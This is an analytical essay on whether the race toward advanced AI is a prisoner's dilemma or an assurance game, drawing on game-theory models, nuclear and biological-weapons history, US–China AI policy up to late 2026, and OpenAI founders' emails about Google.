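Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma implies that fear of a rival did not cause it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties would race even without that fear, because each wants to win more than it wants mutual restraint. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the prisoner's dilemma as a degenerate case in which extreme hostility, not lack of trust, makes fighting the best choice. This is awkward for people who use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why they have no choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, sums up their argument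 as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't", but people who would stop if everyone else did are in an assurance game instead.

When parties meet repeatedly, beliefs about the rival can matter even if every round is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party may hold back today for fear that racing would make the other race tomorrow. A party can also be wrong about the payoffs. If A thinks that winning alone is worth 5 when it is really worth 3, A will race whatever it believes about B, and B may then race out of fear of A. Wrongly calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma could therefore help start a race.

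Fear that a rival is racing can also lead a party to hold back. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and holding back alone 2, but mutual racing is worth 0 because it would cause a disaster. A should then race only if it thinks the chance of B racing is below one third. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

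### Which game the AI race is

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, allows that the race could be an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In the report's model, one of two countries will develop AGI first, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from accidents, misuse or conflict.

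For example, suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that accelerates alone has a chance of 80 percent. Accelerating alone therefore adds 30 percentage points to its chance of gaining an extra 80, which is worth 24. If the shared cost is 10, each country should accelerate whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 40, accelerating alone is a bad bargain. Each country should then accelerate only if it puts the chance of the other doing so above 40 percent. (In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(F − S) is greater than c, where F and S are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival, and c is the shared cost.)

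The model favours racing because both countries bear the full cost once either accelerates, and a second racer adds nothing to it. A country whose rival is already racing therefore always does best to join in. If joining in added more than 24 to the cost, the country would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. The assumption is a large one, since much of the case against racing is that each additional developer racing makes an accident more likely.

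Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, preventive war, loss of control and a seizure of power by whoever runs the system are serious dangers even for the country that wins. A well-informed government should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one it expected to win.

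A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence might still race to build one. In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If inspections had convinced it that the chance of China building one was only 5 percent, it would have held back. Its decision depends on its belief about China, and if that belief is wrong, the United States has started an unnecessary race.

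This argument may not describe actual governments, though. A party acts on the payoffs as it sees them, and a leader who thinks the dangers are manageable may well prefer winning to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman explain what a consistent supporter of racing ought to want, but many supporters may not believe that the system they hope to build could escape their control.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whether fear of a rival can cause a race depends on how bad a loss of control would be. In the paper's model, each of two states either pauses or races, and if a state wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. Losses are measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that each state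 will race whatever the other does when the loss from a catastrophe is below about 1.6, and pause whatever the other does when it is above about 8.9. Between those figures, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so this is the only range in which fear of a rival could cause a race.

If one state is well ahead, it may be willing to pause as long as its pursuer does, while the pursuer, which has more to gain from a sprint, would race regardless. The leader's fear that the pursuer will race would then be accurate, and trusting the pursuer would not stop the race. For some parameter values in the model, the leader pauses even though the pursuer races, because it would rather risk losing than add to the danger.

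Roussel and colleagues think governments have become more worried about losing control, which would make a pause easier to sustain. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards. This is decent evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show whether either government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

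The disagreement is therefore mostly about what leaders believe would happen if they won or lost, and nobody has measured that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and in one version of their payoffs, a slight suspicion of the rival might be enough. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, while mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. They point out that racing is then no longer always better. But if p is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so a party should race if it sees any chance that its rival will.

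### How a small chance of a committed racer can make everyone race

In an assurance game with a threshold of one third, a party may race even when it is 99 percent sure its rival would rather hold back. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this can happen because the rival may be just as worried about the first party.

In the model, two countries choose at the same time whether to arm, and neither knows how reluctant the other is. Reluctance reflects the expense of arming and anything else that deters a leader. Suppose it ranges from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. On the same scale, a country loses 12 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.1 if it alone is armed. A country whose reluctance is below 0.1 will arm whatever its rival does. Each country has only a one percent chance of being committed in this way.

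A country whose cost is 0.2 would prefer that nobody armed. But there is a one percent chance that its rival is committed, so arming avoids an expected loss of 0.12. Arming also brings a 99 percent chance of gaining 0.1, for a total expected benefit of about 0.22. This exceeds the cost, so the country arms. Every country with a cost below about 0.22 does the same, which raises the chance that a rival will arm from one percent to about 2.2 percent. Countries with costs up to 0.36 then arm too, which raises the chance to 3.6 percent, then 5.3, then 7.3. By the eighteenth step everyone arms, including countries with a cost of 10, which would gain almost nothing from being armed alone and very much want to avoid a race.

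The two countries start racing before anyone has seen a weapon, and neither has to be mistaken. Each knows that the other is very unlikely to be committed to arming whatever its rival does, yet each correctly expects the other to arm. They race out of fear, but neither holds a false belief of the kind Merton described, so they would learn nothing new from an accurate report that 99 percent of countries would rather not race.

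The chain can break, however. To reach every country no matter how small the gain from being armed alone, it requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, the chance that a country's cost is c or less, multiplied by the loss from being left unarmed, must be at least c. Suppose instead that one percent of countries are committed and all the others have costs between 5 and 10. A one percent chance of losing 12 is far too small to make any of the others arm, so they can safely hold back. The chain also fails if one country's reluctance to arm is common knowledge, because its rival then has much less to fear.

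Real governments probably do not reason through eighteen steps, or expect their rivals to. But the first few steps are natural. An ordinary official might say, "They probably don't want a race, but they may think that we do," and that belief can be enough to tip a country that was already close to racing.

Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can help, which is surprising because even a committed racer wants its rival to hold back and so will claim to be peaceful. Their solution depends on countries that are fairly inclined to arm but would hold back if they were sure the other side would too. These countries care most about knowing what the rival will do, so they are willing to send a tough message. Committed racers and the most reluctant countries both send a friendly one.

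If both countries send tough messages, both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not a committed racer. If one sends a tough message and the other a friendly one, both arm. If both send friendly messages, the reluctant countries hold back and accept the small risk that the other country is a committed racer. When committed racers are rare enough, exchanging these messages reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero. In a prisoner's dilemma the messages would be useless, because both countries would arm whatever they heard.

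Some friendly messages between rivals have been sincere, and others have been deceptive. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in warship building for 1913, and Baliga and Sjöström treat the offer as sincere, but Germany did not accept it. In 1935 Hitler signed a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep it.

### The German bomb

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb, among them Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and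 raw materials for other weapons. In 1944, two years after Germany had dropped out, the United States spent 0.4 percent of its gross domestic product on its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.

The belief about Germany was false and stayed false. A spiral needs each side to notice what the other is doing, and the Americans worked in secret, so German leaders had little to react to. But the project did speed up a different rival. The article argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets. The Soviets might well have built one eventually anyway, so the American fear probably led them to get the bomb sooner rather than causing them to get it at all.

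Whether the fear fulfilled itself depends partly on how broadly it is stated. The prediction that Germany would soon have the bomb never came true, but the broader prediction that a hostile dictatorship would soon have it came true in 1949, partly because of what the Americans had done. The prediction that "someone" will build dangerous AI is similarly broad, which makes it much more likely to come true and much harder to blame on any particular rival.

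There was also something close to a real test of whether fear of Germany was driving the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944 Allied investigators in Europe found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues carried on. By then the United States had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, so fear of Germany was no longer essential to the project, though it may have been essential to starting it.

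The article does not blame the scientists for what they believed in 1942, when they knew very little about the German programme. It is more critical of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The US Army and Navy disagreed, but their views were disregarded. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. This shows that the fear was wrong, but not that American missile-building caused the larger Soviet force that came later. Showing that would require knowing what Soviet leaders had planned before they saw the American missiles.

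### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and thought the Americans had hidden their programme better.

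For people who reason like this, an American weapons programme is evidence of a threat, and so is the closure of that programme. It did not help the American case when it emerged in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. But the United States had no large hidden programme, and the Soviet effort did not provoke it into starting one. This was only partly because the Soviet effort was secret. After anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but the United States still did not go back to making biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials saw little military use for germs. Not making them was its best choice whatever the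 Soviet Union did, so Soviet fear of an American programme could not bring one about.

It is less clear that the fear caused the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before Nixon's announcement, and its leaders may have seen an advantage in being the only superpower that had them. If so, they would have expanded the programme even if they had believed him, and the supposed American threat was a justification they gave their scientists. Yet the threat may have mattered a good deal to the scientists. Alibek wrote that he believed in the American programme until he toured its former sites in 1991 and found it gone. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards.

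## Whether belief in a race with China helped create one

American leaders have said for years that China is racing the United States to advanced AI. Applying Biggs's test means asking what China would have done if those leaders had believed it was moving slowly. The order of events helps answer this because it shows what each side knew when it acted, and sometimes what it had already decided.

The answer also depends on what the race is for. The Chinese government has openly wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, but a country can want this for the same reasons it wants a leading car industry, without racing to AGI or superintelligence. People who say China is racing often point to its goal of leading in AI, while people who deny it often mean that they see no sign of a race to AGI or superintelligence.

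### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced a plan to make China the global leader in AI by 2030. The survey *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentioned the plan in a passage on the growing talk of an AI "arms race". Its main example of that talk was Russian President Vladimir Putin's statement in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would lead the world. The Chinese plan also aimed for a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society". Barack Obama's administration had begun work on a federal AI policy in 2016, so it is not obvious that China acted first.

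Americans noticed the plan at once. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu dates the American fear of losing an AI race to that year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a sponsored article comparing the contest to the space race. In 2018 the Senate called in Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg to explain a scandal over his users' personal data. He told senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2019 the Secretary of Defense, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

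These people had evidence that China meant to compete, since its government had said so and named a date. They had much less evidence that China would take dangerous risks to come first. China committed to its plan before the Americans reacted, so their reaction cannot explain why China made the plan, though it might have changed how China carried it out.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly made a much stronger claim in private that year. According to a New Yorker account summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He wanted billions of dollars in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. When the officials asked how he knew, he replied "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Intelligence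 agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official who looked into it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

If the official was right, Altman may not have believed the claim himself. In any case, it is hard to see how the claim could have fulfilled itself. He made it in private to people who checked it and found nothing, so the Chinese government had no American project to fear.

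### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

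There were good reasons to think China was a strong competitor. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that China's output of AI research rose sharply relative to America's, even when papers were weighted by citations. But GPT-3, the language model that had most impressed people by then, came from OpenAI.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support. Jin and colleagues call this a decisive shift because the controls directly targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, traces the controls to a few officials who had moved between the commission, a Georgetown University think tank and the White House.

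Belief in a race clearly influenced this administration. In January 2025 Axios reporters, who had spoken to its senior officials throughout, wrote that "every move" had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". But they were describing the whole period, and according to Transformer the most dramatic ideas, such as that AGI would arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting dominance, took hold only after ChatGPT. There was also an older reason for controls, which is that the same AI systems have civilian and military uses. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review by He and Heeks, found that the narrative came largely from treating AI as a security matter for this reason. A government that wanted to keep advanced chips out of a rival's weapons might have imposed much the same controls without believing in a race to AGI.

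Chinese companies adapted to the controls. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made a compliant chip called the H800, and DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, used it for the models that later made it famous. Advanced chips also reached China through Southeast Asia, as the commentator Brian Wong describes in Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*. Washington tightened the controls again in 2023 and 2024.

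### The call for an American AGI project

By 2024 some Americans wanted their government to race. That June Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power plants. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, so he was predicting that it would race rather than reporting that it already was.

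That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. As worded, this was a proposal for the United States to race, and it would have been one whatever China was doing.

Chinese AI companies were catching up with Western ones in 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that Zhipu matched the best Western models early that year and DeepSeek did so at the end of it. But they found no sign that the Chinese government was investing in anything like a Manhattan Project. The government responded to the companies' success by promoting the use of AI throughout the economy.

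DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Lawfare describes as having imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump had been right. R1 can hardly have been the reason Trump revoked the order, because it came out the same day. That makes it a poor example of a complete turn of the spiral, in which American controls would have forced DeepSeek to be efficient and its success would then have frightened the Americans into dropping their safety rules. R1 did give people who already wanted less regulation a better argument, and there were soon new calls to deregulate.

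### The 2025 Action Plan and China's plans

Both American parties now talked about a race. Abiri cites Biden's statement in his farewell address that "America — not China" must lead in AI, and a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China. In July the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, and wrote at the start that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

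But not all of Trump's officials meant a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack" (American chips, software and standards). China is certainly competing in that kind of race, but selling fewer chips than a rival would not be catastrophic enough to excuse a developer for endangering the public. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially".

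China's official response was conciliatory. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, Premier Li Qiang announced an international action plan on governing AI and called for "global solidarity". Governments say such things partly for show, but China's domestic plans were also quite unlike what Americans believed them to be. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive account of Chinese AI strategy, focuses on getting factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

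The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Even this may sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses. Officials at China's main economic planning agency have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did not give any country lasting control of it through a lead of a few months.

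### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that Americans made the narrative

Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued at greatest length that the race with China is largely an American story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes extensively from his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In that chapter, he says that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win". He says the stronger versions of the story circulate almost entirely in the West, and many of the people who spread them benefit from the resulting investment and light regulation. The race to AGI that does exist, he says, is mostly between US-based companies.

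He and Loke expect the two countries to be rivals in AI as in other fields, and they support their narrower claim with evidence about Chinese policy. They report that most influential advisers in China doubt that AGI is close and see current methods as promising but probably inadequate. The top leadership has not made AGI a national target. A 2024 party resolution, which Xi Jinping helped to draft, proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025, leading Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support.

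He worries that the two sides don't agree on what is at stake. Some Americans think the winner will dominate the world, while other Americans and most Chinese officials see AI as an important but fairly normal technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held "vastly different conceptions" of what a nuclear weapon could do. A government that thinks it is promoting an industry may not realise that its rival sees the same policy as a bid for world domination. This resembles Butterfield's problem of leaders who can't see the fear they cause.

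In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the history of how the technology industry has used the race with China to argue for American policies, from export controls and military contracts to lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on the study, gives many examples. In its 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy, chips and data centres he had said the country needed.

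Anthropic and Nvidia also drew opposite conclusions from the premise that America was in a race with China. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would not get powerful AI first, while Nvidia said that America would win by selling its technology to the world. When a premise supports whatever its user was already selling, there is reason to suspect that it had little influence on the conclusion. But some advocates of the race belief would profit whether or not the race was real, so their profit does not show that the belief was false. Liu acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe in it. The study's method is good for finding out who promoted the belief and what they gained, but it cannot establish what the Chinese government intended, or whether American officials would have come to fear China without lobbying.

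Rendall and colleagues draw heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh in their October 2026 paper and add some tests of their own. They say that neither country has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They compare the technology companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they had inside information and an interest in the resulting policies. They also doubt that the American government has consistently raced, since it keeps loosening its chip controls. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a January 2026 rule lets the government review sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

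Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. On their account, the belief is still false but might come true, like A's belief in the spring, before B's managers had heard about the shorter tests.

### The case for Chinese ambition

The obvious objection is that China's ambitions predate most American provocations. Five years before the chip controls, China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Jin and colleagues find technological self-reliance among the national priorities in the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020). Even if the American government had never heard of an AI race, it would still have faced a large, wealthy rival determined to depend less on American technology and to become the best in the field.

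Investment is also a poor guide to what China wants. People who doubt that China is racing often cite gaps like the one between Zhipu, which has raised about $2 billion, and OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. But Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, attributes the gap partly to China's shortage of advanced chips and capital, which would make it unwise for Chinese companies to stake everything on building ever larger models. If she is right, some of China's apparent restraint may be an effect of the controls. A supporter of the deterrence model could argue that the controls are working, and that China would race much harder without them.

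A secret Chinese AGI project is difficult to rule out. Abiri points out that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules, because it doesn't hold the open hearings that make American policy easier to follow. Governments can also hide very large projects, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme even after signing a treaty against such weapons. But a sizeable Chinese AGI project would need enormous numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than laboratories, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power.

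There are also some real signs of a more strategic attitude. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities have told leading Chinese AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States in case they give away secrets or are detained. The government could have given this travel advice to protect its position in a race it means to win, or because it is afraid of the United States.

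Chinese company leaders are more openly ambitious than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In November 2026, the blogger jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that they now talk freely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. So the 2025 Wire China article may understate how much Chinese developers now want AGI, even if it was right about their government.

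These Chinese companies had reason to hurry even without a frightened government. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so a Chinese developer has plenty of competitors at home. ChatGPT had also shown how many people would use such a product. A company that wants AGI because customers would pay for it would have wanted it even if no American had mentioned a race. Commercial motives might also have been enough for the American companies. If so, belief in a race with China did not cause them to hurry either, and much of what they say about China is an argument for government help rather than the reason for their hurry.

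### The end of 2026

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

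It is hard to say whether the essay makes a race more or less likely. Fear of losing control gives governments a reason for mutual restraint, as Katzke and Futerman argued. But a government that expects an intelligence explosion has more to fear from coming second. Chinese officials who saw AI as a new kind of electricity had little reason to panic over an American lead of six months. If they come to share Aschenbrenner's view of what the winner gets, they may also conclude that their own country has to win.

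For now their published policy leans towards caution. Thorbecke reports that the latest version of Beijing's AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were describing. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen a few days after the *Qiushi* essay was published, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails.

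A less reassuring sign came in October, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Technology controls are one of the two features of the nuclear race that Rendall and colleagues said they did not yet see, so the proposal weakens their case, but only a little, because it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A country that hoped to dominate the world with superintelligence would not normally let its companies release their best models for Americans to download.

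The draft could be a response to American controls, an attempt to protect a growing industry, or a sensible precaution against misuse. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell which reason mattered most, and any one of them would have been reason enough to write a similar draft.

### Words, restrictions and ambition

American race talk alone seems to have had little effect on what China does. The best evidence that it had some comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at the Shanghai conference when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is how a spiral would work, with hawks on one side weakening doves on the other. But it is one remark, and China has kept adding guardrails. If race talk were enough to set off a Chinese race to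 AGI, one would expect a Five-Year Plan written after eight years of it to do more than promise to explore development paths.

Beijing may react more to calls for slowing down. In the version of her column that ran in Newsday, Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion has some basis, since the United States has spent four years openly trying to do so. Past restrictions can make later reassurance harder to believe, much as Alibek and his colleagues refused to believe Nixon.

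There is better evidence of a response to the restrictions themselves. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied, or "forked," online projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods for running AI on less hardware.

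These are correlations, and the comparison with American projects can't rule out other causes that affected China more, such as pride in its own new models. Still, the timing and subject of the research are consistent with the controls having prompted it, since people who are short of chips have an obvious reason to study how to do without them. Phenomenal World (2025) goes further and judges that the controls were "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it".

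But copying code and making models cheaper to run are not racing. They are evidence that the controls pushed Chinese AI towards efficiency, open models and domestic chips, but not that Chinese developers became less careful or set out to reach AGI first. The controls may have slowed China's most advanced work while strengthening its determination to do without the United States. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say whether China is further ahead or further behind than it would have been without them.

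China's will to make its own chips may also outlast the export controls. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over a suspected capability in its chips, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency as a result, whether or not the suspicion was true. Sacks has argued that selling chips to China is better than giving it an incentive to build its own, which is the spiral model applied to hardware. He may have been right in 2022, but by 2025 China had learned that the United States could cut off its supply, and it would still know this if sales resumed.

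China may respond to the controls in some way other than developing AI faster. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, gives a similar warning in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. These are forecasts, but they are a reason not to judge the controls only by their effect on AI development in China.

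China's independent ambition is the best documented of the three, if it means an ambition to lead in AI and rely less on foreigners. Both aims appear in plans published before the controls. The Chinese government would probably have pursued them whatever Americans believed, though the controls gave it a reason to pursue self-reliance faster. American fear therefore seems to have sped up a general rivalry over AI that was already under way.

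The public evidence suggests, however, that the Chinese government had not joined a race to superintelligence by the end of 2026, though some Chinese companies were moving closer to the American way of thinking. So the American belief that China is racing has mostly stayed false, like the belief in a German atomic bomb in 1944. The American belief may still come true. The clearest signs would be the government gathering the country's computing power into one project and Chinese companies ceasing to publish their best models. Even then, outsiders would need access to Beijing's private deliberations to know whether Chinese leaders had been frightened by the United States, persuaded by their own engineers or convinced by the same arguments as the Americans.

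## How fear of each other drove the AI companies

Chinese leaders' private discussions of American AI remain secret, but a lawsuit has made public some of what OpenAI's founders told each other about Google. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for turning a nonprofit into a business. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether he was right. The case and OpenAI's blog posts released years of private messages, which a reader compiled as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The record is incomplete, and each side had reason to pick messages that suited it, but the founders wrote the messages before they knew how things would turn out.

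### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI company run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give its technology to the world through a nonprofit.

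Musk had his own quarrel with Google. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. He gave this account to a jury a decade later and may have simplified it, but his emails from the time show the same fear. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

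These messages are mostly about who would win. The founders discussed Google's chips, salaries and research papers at length, but offered little evidence that Google was giving up caution to come first. The closest they came was in 2018, when Greg Brockman, another founder, referred to Musk's view that safety work at other institutions was a "fig leaf". Google was well ahead of its competitors, so it had little reason to hurry. The founders had good reason to think Google might reach AGI first, but much less reason to think it would then rule the world.

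They responded by building a competitor. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received far less, with under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). Musk also told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is dangerous in an assurance game, even if it is good advice in business, because a party that always overestimates the chance that its rival will race will sometimes race when it should have held back.

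By July 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He and Brockman were also negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. That September they told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

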